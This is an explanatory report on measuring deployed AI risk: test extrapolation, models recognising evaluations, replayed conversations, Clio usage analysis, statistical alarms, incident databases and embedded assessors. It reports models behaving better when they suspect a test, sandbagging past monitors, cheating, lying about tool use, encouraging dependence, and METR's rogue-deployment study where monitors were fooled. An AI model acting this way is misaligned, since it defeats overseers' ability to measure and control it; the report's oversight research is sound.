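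Most of the misuse tests measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. But real instructions can take many forms, so finding the chance of any useful answer means sampling each query repeatedly. A smaller experiment that did this with 10,000 queries took at least a million answers.

The method also requires test queries that come from the same source as the real ones. Real queries can change after release, because attackers adapt to a model's refusals and people find new uses for a more capable model. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude, just enough to get from 10,000 tests to 10 million conversations. They think the method could extrapolate further but have not checked. The developer also has to identify a behaviour before it can use the method to forecast it. OpenAI had no measure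 of sycophancy in April 2025, so it would have had no scores to extrapolate.

### Models that recognise a test

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, testers checked it for sycophancy by pressing it on political questions. The model's response included "I think you're testing me" and a request that they be honest about it (Fortune, 2025). The testers admitted that the test was somewhat clumsy.

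Better-designed tests are often recognisable too. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real conversations. When given a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real conversation, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In each of the three closed model families studied, the newest model did best. The results depend on how the question is worded, because wording that brings out this ability in one model may fail with another.

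Being able to recognise a test when asked, thinking about it unprompted, and acting on it are three different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which of these they measure.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and fewer when they introduced reasoning about being tested. This is good evidence that awareness affects behaviour, because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites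 work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when the models say they are being tested.

The effect may be growing in some models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying it was part of a benchmark. Adding the line lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7% of attempts, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. Fable 5.2 may also cheat on this task more than 34% of the time in real use, since it may have suspected a test even without the line.

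Running more tests cannot correct this kind of error. Suppose a model behaves badly in 10% of real conversations and 10% of tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 1% of tests it does recognise. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate will be about 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. Increasing the number of tests from a thousand to a million would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 1.9% rather than 10%.

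A test can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse in a simulation because it has detected that its actions there have no consequences. An assessor who knows only that a model recognised the test can't tell whether to adjust the result up or down.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this complaint about Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The complaint is that Anthropic did not estimate how much those choices had changed, or in which direction. Without that, readers know that the audit is less reliable but not what to believe instead.

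Some assessors have responded by reporting less. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had shown many clear signs of recognising all three scenarios, and the company did not trust its behaviour to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment for the same reason. This is more honest than publishing a reassuring number, but it gives the public no result.

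Capability tests have a related weakness. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform on a test without its monitors detecting it. The tests pushed Astra to evade the monitors, so this isn't evidence that it would do so on its own. But a capability threshold is of little use if a model can deliberately score below it.

### Replaying real conversations

A test is harder for a model to recognise if it is built from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI builds such tests. The company takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying information and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grading program checks it for about 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the released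 model will misbehave. After the release, it runs the same grading program on real conversations to check the forecast.

This made the tests much harder for the model to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional test conversations as tests, often because of obvious clues such as an exam-style question. It gave that label to only 5.4% of real conversations, and the rate for replayed conversations was much closer to this than to the rate for traditional tests.

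The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. These percentages come from only 13 cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

For GPT-5.4, replaying the conversations was about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay did better mainly where behaviour had changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a warning. The researchers finalised these forecasts before looking at the real results, although they had improved the method after the model's release.

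| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had performed a search. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21. Most of the largest forecasting errors arose because the replay environment differed from the real product. The researchers estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the two had matched.

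Tools make such a match difficult because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and websites outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the real files and websites could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore tried using another model to imitate the tools' responses on its employees' coding tasks. When the imitating model had access to the original code, past responses and read-only network services, a model trying to pick out the real version was right only about half the time.

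Replay can also find behaviour that nobody had listed. An automated review of the replayed conversations would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. A similar review might well have caught the flattery of April 2025, which was common enough to show up in a small sample.

Replaying real conversations can still miss rare harms. The study of GPT-5.4 used 700,000 of them to check for new kinds of misbehaviour, and could rule out only those that occur more often than about three times in 100,000. A kind of misbehaviour just below that rate could still occur nearly 300 times a day across 10 million daily conversations. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

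Slow harms are also hard to detect with replays, because each replay tests a single reply and an earlier model wrote the replies before it. If a new model would gradually make someone dependent on it over weeks, the old conversation will not show that happening. In early experiments, simulating several further replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but the graders still judged one reply at a time.

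OpenAI now tracks, among other behaviours, how often its chatbot encourages users to depend on it emotionally, which is close to the failure of 2025. GPT-5.2 did this in about 13 of every 100,000 replies. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 11, and the rate after release was 32.

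## Watching systems in use: usage analysis, statistical alarms and incident records

OpenAI learned only by checking conversations after the release that GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional dependence more often than forecast. Some facts about a model don't exist until people use it, such as what they ask for and what they do with the answers. Most of this evidence is in developers' private usage data, so outsiders depend largely on news reports and the databases built from them.

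### How Clio summarises conversations

People send Claude millions of messages a day, far more than Anthropic's staff could read, and many users would object if they tried. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built instead, in which AI models read the conversations and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them.

Clio first has a model answer a fixed set of questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants done. It converts each answer into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for answers that have similar meanings. It then uses these numbers to group similar answers. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description. Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a heading such as "writing assistance" and work down. If several hundred accounts asked for help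 in probing the same payment software, their requests might be grouped together even if no two used the same words.

To protect privacy, Clio instructs its models to leave identifying details out of both conversation summaries and group descriptions. It also drops any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes descriptions that still contain private information. Anthropic audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions. In a test on almost 20,000 invented chats with known subjects, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% expected from guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so 10 million would cost about $4,900 at the same rate.

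For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace a group back to its accounts and read flagged conversations. This is more intrusive, but the company must identify an account to ban it.

### What usage analysis has found

Clio has been most useful against coordinated abuse. In one case it found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, so a filter that checked one conversation at a time would have passed them all. Staff looked at the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them.

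Anthropic has also used Clio when it did not know what to look for, as in October 2024, when Claude gained the ability to operate a computer. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers too. They had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then looked for groups of conversations where the classifiers disagreed with the ratings. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, so it can't reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers share.

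In 2026, outside researchers used the tool, by then called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford group found that in more than half of its conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. Risk assessors need to know about this delegation because it raises the harm that an ordinary error can do, and no capability test would reveal it.

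The researchers saw only group descriptions and percentages, so they could not check a surprising result against the conversations behind it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says the company withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading groups. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in every one. The descriptions also tend to sound alarming. For example, agreeing with a user may be described as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic therefore advises against using the groups to estimate how common a harm is. It recommends instead sorting conversations into fixed categories and letting Claude answer that nothing notable happened.

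Clio is also poor at finding rare events. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it would not be useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse, which is the main concern with biological weapons.

### The dispute over privacy

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested Clio's privacy protections on a local copy of the system. They planted specially written conversations among the ones it was analysing and got it to reveal private details from invented medical chats. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The model that checks for private information missed major leaks.

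Anthropic had commissioned a group at Imperial College London to audit the pilot's data. The auditors spent two weeks trying to identify users and could not, but they worked from the published results and did not plant conversations. Anthropic considers planting impractical because an attacker would not know when a study was collecting data or what questions it covered, and most planted conversations would never enter the sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could have that information, and that malicious groups already create very large numbers of fake conversations.

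Random sampling is a stronger defence than this exchange suggests. Suppose a study samples one conversation in 400 and drops groups smaller than 50. An attacker would have to plant about 20,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample. The victim's conversation would still have only a one-in-400 chance of being sampled, so an attempt to expose a chosen person this way would usually fail. The danger grows if studies become larger or more frequent, as Anthropic hopes they will.

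Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. *CanaryBench* (2026), a study of leaks from conversation summaries, also recommends considering differential privacy for published counts. This technique adds random noise so that the result barely depends on any one person's data. Tamkin and colleagues found formal privacy guarantees of this kind difficult to apply to written descriptions. Both measures also make monitoring less sensitive, because they hide a group of 30 people whether its members are discussing an illness or doing something dangerous.

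### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Once a developer knows about a harm, it needs to notice if the harm becomes more common. Running a standard statistical test every day makes false alarms more likely, because the test's error rate applies to a single test. If the developer tests each day's data separately for two weeks and investigates whenever a result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, even if nothing has changed. Adding each day's data to the earlier data and testing the total slows the growth in false alarms, but one is still certain to occur eventually if the checks continue indefinitely.

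Sequential methods allow constant checking. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) applied them to AI models in use, with the aim of sounding an alarm only when a change does harm.

Suppose a developer tolerates harmful replies at a rate of 0.1% and fears that the rate has risen to 0.3%. It keeps a score that starts at 1. A harmful reply is three times as likely at the feared rate, so each one multiplies the score by 3. A harmless reply is slightly less likely, so each one multiplies the score by 0.997/0.999, or about 0.998. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 20.

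If the true rate is 0.1%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × (0.997/0.999) = 0.003 + 0.997 = 1

The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. If more than one in 20 such gamblers reached $20 and stopped, gamblers as a group would profit, which fair bets do not allow. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, no matter how long the developer monitors the score or how often it checks.

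| Harmful cases so far | The alarm sounds if they all fall within about the first |
|---|---|
| 3 | 150 cases |
| 4 | 700 cases |
| 5 | 1,250 cases |
| 6 | 1,800 cases |
| 7 | 2,350 cases |

If the true rate is 0.3%, the logarithm of the score rises by about 0.0013 per case on average. The alarm sounds when the logarithm reaches log 20, or about 3, which would take about 2,300 cases at that rate. The actual average is nearer 2,600, because the last harmful case usually pushes the score past 20.

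The score is slow to detect a rise in the rate that starts late. After 5,000 cases at the tolerated rate, it will typically have fallen to about 0.01, and if the rate then triples, the score takes roughly 3,500 more cases to get back to 1. A developer can avoid this by never letting the score fall below 1. The alarm then reacts faster to a late change, but the 5% guarantee no longer holds, and there will eventually be a false alarm.

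### Making a few human judgements go further

A popular chatbot handles 2,300 conversations in well under a minute, but reviewers have to decide which of them were harmful. If they can judge 100 conversations a day, the alarm takes about 23 days to go off. For a harm 100 times rarer, it would take more than six years.

An AI judge is much faster but makes mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a large number of AI judgements with a small number of human ones. In its simplest form, their estimate is

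risk = human rate on the checked sample + (AI rate on the unchecked sample − AI rate on the checked sample)

Suppose people find harm in 0.3% of the conversations they check. The AI judge flags 0.5% of those conversations, but only 0.4% of a much larger unchecked set. The checked sample was apparently a little worse than usual, so the estimate becomes 0.3% + (0.4% − 0.5%) = 0.2%. If the judge flags too many conversations in both sets, the error cancels out. When the judge is unreliable, the method gives the difference in brackets less weight.

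The alarm sounds when a low estimate of the average risk since release exceeds a high estimate of the original risk plus an agreed tolerance. The limit on false alarms holds no matter how bad the AI judge is, because a bad judge only delays the alarm.

In the experiments, each time step included one example with a human label and 15 without. One experiment gradually added noise to the pictures shown to an image classifier. The other gave a small language model questions that became too hard for it after step 200.

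| | Images | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk passes the limit | Step 600 | Step 280 |
| Alarm with human and AI labels | About step 760 | About step 500 |
| Alarm with human labels only | About step 800 | About step 530 |

A method that used no human labels never raised an alarm on the images. Adding AI labels to the human ones shortened the delay by 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. Better AI judges helped more; on the questions, the average alarm came at about step 509 with the weakest judge and step 450 with the strongest.

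Zhang and colleagues allowed a false alarm in up to 25% of deployments, so a developer that wanted the usual limit of 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm. Their tasks also had definite right answers, but reviewers may disagree about whether a reply was sycophantic, and the method treats their judgments as correct.

The method can also be slow to detect an increase in risk, because it tracks the average since monitoring began. If a harm has occurred at 0.1% for a year and then jumps to 0.3%, the average does not pass 0.2% for another year. Starting a new average with each model version or new tool would prevent this delay, but the developer would have to divide its allowance for false alarms among the averages.

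### Inferring where a risk comes from

An alarm of this kind shows that a risk has grown but not why. Banerjee and Raju raise this objection to Zhang and colleagues' method and propose CENTRY, which is meant to infer the source of the risk continuously.

CENTRY predicts how an AI system will interact with its surroundings and compares the prediction with what happens. It uses any mismatch as evidence about three hidden quantities: the risks from the system's data, hardware and models. CENTRY models these risks as changing slowly and tracks the system's moment-to-moment behaviour separately, so that a brief anomaly does not register as a lasting change. If a component's estimated risk rises too far, CENTRY changes how the system uses that component.

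Each component has a budget, and the total risk has to stay within the total budget:

R(data) + R(hardware) + R(models) ≤ B(data) + B(hardware) + B(models)

Suppose an operator accepts an expected loss of $10 million a year and allots $3 million of it to data, $2 million to hardware and $5 million to models. If CENTRY estimates the risks at $4 million for data, $1 million for hardware and $4 million for models, the $9 million total is within budget. But the data risk exceeds its allotment, so the operator would know to look at the data first.

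It is unclear whether anyone can make these estimates from behaviour. A chatbot that starts flattering its users may have learned from bad data or have a badly designed reward, and its replies could look the same either way. Banerjee and Raju accept that behaviour alone may not separate the sources. They describe the division as a tool for diagnosis and budgeting, and do not claim that the parts are causally independent. They also leave out human oversight, outside tools and the setting in which people use the system, though they say that a user of the method could add them. In the invented payment-theft example, the largest change was the rise in attempts, which came from the criminals and does not fit naturally into any of CENTRY's three components.

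Banerjee and Raju prove results about how quickly CENTRY would detect a problem and how often it would raise a false alarm, but each result depends on stated assumptions. Their demonstration is an illustrative example, and no one has yet tried CENTRY on a system in use. A developer choosing a monitor today has better evidence for the simpler alarms.

### Public records of incidents

Outsiders who can't see usage data can still collect reports of harm. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, gives each event one number however many news stories cover it. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database added 148 events between May and July, bringing the numbering to 1,618. The largest group was scams and impersonation, with 27 events. The numbering has since passed 1,780, according to an entry on the database's *Large language model developers* page.

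The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the automated count of news reports that Qiao and colleagues used, listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards on 5 December 2026. It had grown by roughly 25 entries a day since late September, when it listed about 17,990.

The totals differ more than tenfold partly because the OECD monitor includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not. Of the eight entries dated 5 December, only three were incidents, including a romance scam that used AI-generated pictures. The hazards included a speech by the head of MI6 and an investor's warning about human extinction. The count can therefore rise because prominent people talk about AI more. The software also seems to count some events twice. On 4 December it made two entries for a fall in Bitcoin's price caused by fears that AI would break its encryption.

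The smaller database has human editors, whose choices affect its numbers in another way. At least 15 of the 148 new events took place in Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 entries on political influence. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election there and searched back through the local news. He warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. In the previous quarter, he had searched news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for events that the database had missed. These searches improve the database's coverage of places that the international press ignores, but they make one quarter hard to compare with the next.

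Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, writes that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 already exceeded the 2024 total. Harm probably grew, since far more people were using AI, but nobody can say how much of the rise came from journalists paying more attention. The records also lack the usage data needed to calculate incident rates. For example, the batch from May to July includes 18 events involving robots, self-driving cars and other machines, but not how far the machines travelled or how long they worked.

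Companies could fill many of the gaps. The AI Incident Database began recording their responses to incidents, as is done in cybersecurity, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the 962 incidents then on record, found very few official responses. The database's founder now thinks the effort probably can't advance unless companies' lawyers and engineers work together more closely. Governments have not made up for the lack of company responses, although some laws now require incident reports. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they studied had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

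Incident records are better for discovering kinds of harm than for measuring how common they are. One well-documented case is enough to show that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, and developers can then write a test for that behavior. But a regulator who wants to know whether such cases doubled last year needs usage data.

### Models that nobody can watch

All monitoring depends on someone keeping a record. Anthropic had no log of what its classifiers would have flagged on its contractor platforms. With open-weight models, such records are usually missing. Once people run a model on their own computers, its developer has no conversations to analyse and cannot raise an alarm. Companies that host these models for others could run something like Clio on their servers, but criminals who want to escape notice can choose not to use those companies.

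This also makes the records of monitored models harder to interpret. Suppose a developer bans the payment thieves, and half of them switch to a model they have downloaded. The developer's data will show a large fall in attempts, but the number of companies attacked will fall by much less. Only evidence from the victims, such as police reports and insurance claims, would cover both groups.

Even for a closed model, usage analysis covers only part of how the model is used. Anthropic's research pilot left out its business customers and everyone who builds products on its models, and Clio's safety investigations exclude some organisations whose agreements prevent Anthropic from keeping their data. Businesses have good reasons to want their data excluded, but they are also where an AI agent is likely to have access to payments, customer records and other people's systems.

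### Harms that build up slowly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for a harm that users may not notice. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that Claude might distort a person's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. In one pattern, people asked Claude to write every message in a romantic relationship and apparently sent the messages word for word. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

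Severe potential for this kind of harm appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Even at one in 2,000, a service with 10 million conversations a day would have 5,000 such conversations a day. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, though the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Users also gave the moderate or severe cases a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A developer that monitored satisfaction would mistake the problem for an improvement, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

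Privacy rules limited the study to one conversation at a time, so it measured the potential for harm and could seldom track what happened to the people involved. Signs of trouble may also be spread too thinly to show up in a single conversation. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) tested six models on conversations in which a user showed signs of distress. Two Claude models met support workers' standards in 68% to 97% of conversations when the signs came close together, and in 59% to 87% when they were scattered through ordinary talk about work or study. The gap was larger for the other models. An AI monitor reading the same conversations may well miss the same signs.

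Slow harms are also hard for a statistical alarm to catch. A sudden change stands out against the previous month, but if people become slightly more dependent on AI every month, the baseline rises too and each month's change looks small. The best evidence would come from following volunteers for a year or more, alongside similar people who use AI less. That would require linking each person's conversations over time, which Anthropic avoids when it uses Clio for research. Its privacy assessment relies on each study drawing a new random sample, and the company says it would have to revisit that assessment before supporting research that follows the same people.

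## Outside assessors inside AI companies

Developers hold most of the evidence, so outsiders need a way to check what developers report. Until recently, an outside assessor usually tested a model over the internet shortly before its release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that auditors in established industries draw extensively on nonpublic information, but even the best outside assessments of AI do not. In 2026 a few assessors began working inside the companies.

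### What a test of the finished model misses

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in October that progress had outpaced several methods of managing risk, with "risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself" (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). It plans to work with developers on new technical practices and controls, which could later inform formal standards. It does not want to make them compulsory.

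Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons that testing the final version of a model is not enough. A model can cause harm inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with the model that will replace it. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

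Training can also hide a problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, GovAI, 2026) cites evidence that signs of scheming can grow during training and then disappear from view, because the model stops writing out the relevant reasoning or learns to word it innocently. While OpenAI was training its o3 model, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. An assessor who sees only the final version cannot tell whether a clean result means the problem never arose or that it is no longer visible.

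A company's procedures are just as hard to judge from outside. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent activity. But the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. If agents take 10 million actions a day, missing 0.1% means missing 10,000 actions. The risk depends on which actions are missed, and only someone who can see the internal systems can find that out.

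### METR's first Frontier Risk Report

METR examined these internal risks at four companies in its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026 and came out in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' reasoning. They also supplied nonpublic information, including how they used the models internally.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside a company had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission.

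To judge the means, METR used six benchmarks, the companies' accounts of what their agents did, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

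METR assessed motive by collecting incidents from published safety reports, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. Agents often cheated on hard tasks, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

Opportunity depended mainly on monitoring. The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving agent, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors had no access to the researcher's notes, but an AI agent would have had to write out similar plans in its reasoning, where the monitors would have caught them almost immediately. METR therefore thought that models of the time would find it very hard to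 do the same.

It concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

METR did not expect this conclusion to last, and warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. One of the main supports for the conclusion was that models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. That support has already weakened, as Charnock and colleagues note that Astra does much better without written reasoning than its predecessor did. METR also relied on companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Those statements don't cover accidents, such as when Anthropic exposed private reasoning to grading.

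The public saw only part of the evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which nonpublic evidence could appear in the published version, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary. Even so, METR could say more than in its earlier projects. For misalignment risks, it considers periodically assessing a whole company much more promising than assessing one model at release.

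### GovAI's proposal

The researcher's three weeks at Anthropic were the first example of what Charnock and colleagues call an embedded assessment. The assessor usually works in the developer's offices, with about the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. In the Anthropic pilot, the researcher used this access to find several weaknesses that the company had not known about. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with Anthropic's infrastructure.

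Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with three areas:

- **Monitoring of internal agents:** whether monitors cover the activity that matters and recognise harm, and whether a warning reaches a reviewer in time.
- **Security controls and permissions:** whether agents can leave their restricted environments, or obtain data, computing power or login credentials that their tasks do not require.
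- **Alignment:** whether harmful tendencies appear at any stage of training or use, and whether today's methods of preventing them will work on more capable models.

As part of the work on alignment, assessors would ask staff whether current methods will still be reliable in three, six and twelve months. This is a good idea because, unlike a rating such as "low", the answers come with dates, so an assessor could check a year later which employees had been right.

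Developers and assessors would have to settle seven questions before starting.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | Any of the three areas, and others later | At least all three |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All of these; the company must give a reason for refusing a request |
| How long does the work last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
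| When does it take place? | When the company chooses, at intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them beforehand |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
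| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body |

The developer would also publish its response to each report, with a plan for the recommendations it accepted. As the practice matures, assessors would take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body.

The argument for continuous assessment is that monitoring systems change along with the models. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by almost 80% in three months, so even assessors who visited every quarter would find a noticeably different company each time.

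### Promises and pilots

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded assessors whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman promised soon afterwards that OpenAI would give independent assessors "employee-like access". The heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

| Date | Assessor and company | People and time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | METR at Anthropic | One person, three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents |
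| July and August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Six days on site | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident |
| Announced October 2026 | METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risk assessments |
| Announced November 2026 | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models undermine attempts to align or control them |
| From December 2026 | Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests |

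Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI chose four assessors for its first phase, including METR and Goodfire, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

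OpenAI's programme is much narrower than the one Altman promised. Transluce, a non-profit research group, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance, although outsiders often learn what to look for from such conversations.

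OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The company also said it expects to deepen the arrangements, and Transluce expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily. He concludes that the pilot does not fulfil Altman's pledge, but thinks it could plausibly satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

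### Independence when the company controls access

An assessor who needs the company's permission to enter has a reason to avoid offending it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, sets out some protections. AI companies should not own or govern their assessors, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings. Each company should have several assessors, who should be free to disagree in public.

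Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Accenture is a harder case because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent assessment. If much of Anthropic's $1 billion went to assessors, they could come to depend on the company they were judging, which Anthropic says they should not do. A shared fund that several developers paid into, with someone else choosing the assessors, would weaken that dependence.

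The company still controls access when an assessor refuses payment. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant its requests for more information. In return, Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo negotiated a similar right, which has already proved useful. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so far that Apollo could not reach a definite finding. The public now knows not to take an inconclusive result as reassurance, but Apollo still doesn't have the access.

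### Confidentiality and bad news

Developers worry that assessors will learn trade secrets, including by overhearing them. Charnock and colleagues answer that having assessors work in the company's office can be safer than giving them remote access, since the company can supply the computers, record what assessors do and check what they take away. They also suggest a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor. With strict enough rules, an assessor might be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

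Rules for redaction are harder to settle. Under the GovAI proposal, a company could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the assessor would state whether the redacted material mattered to the conclusions. METR made this kind of disclosure in its heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic, listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

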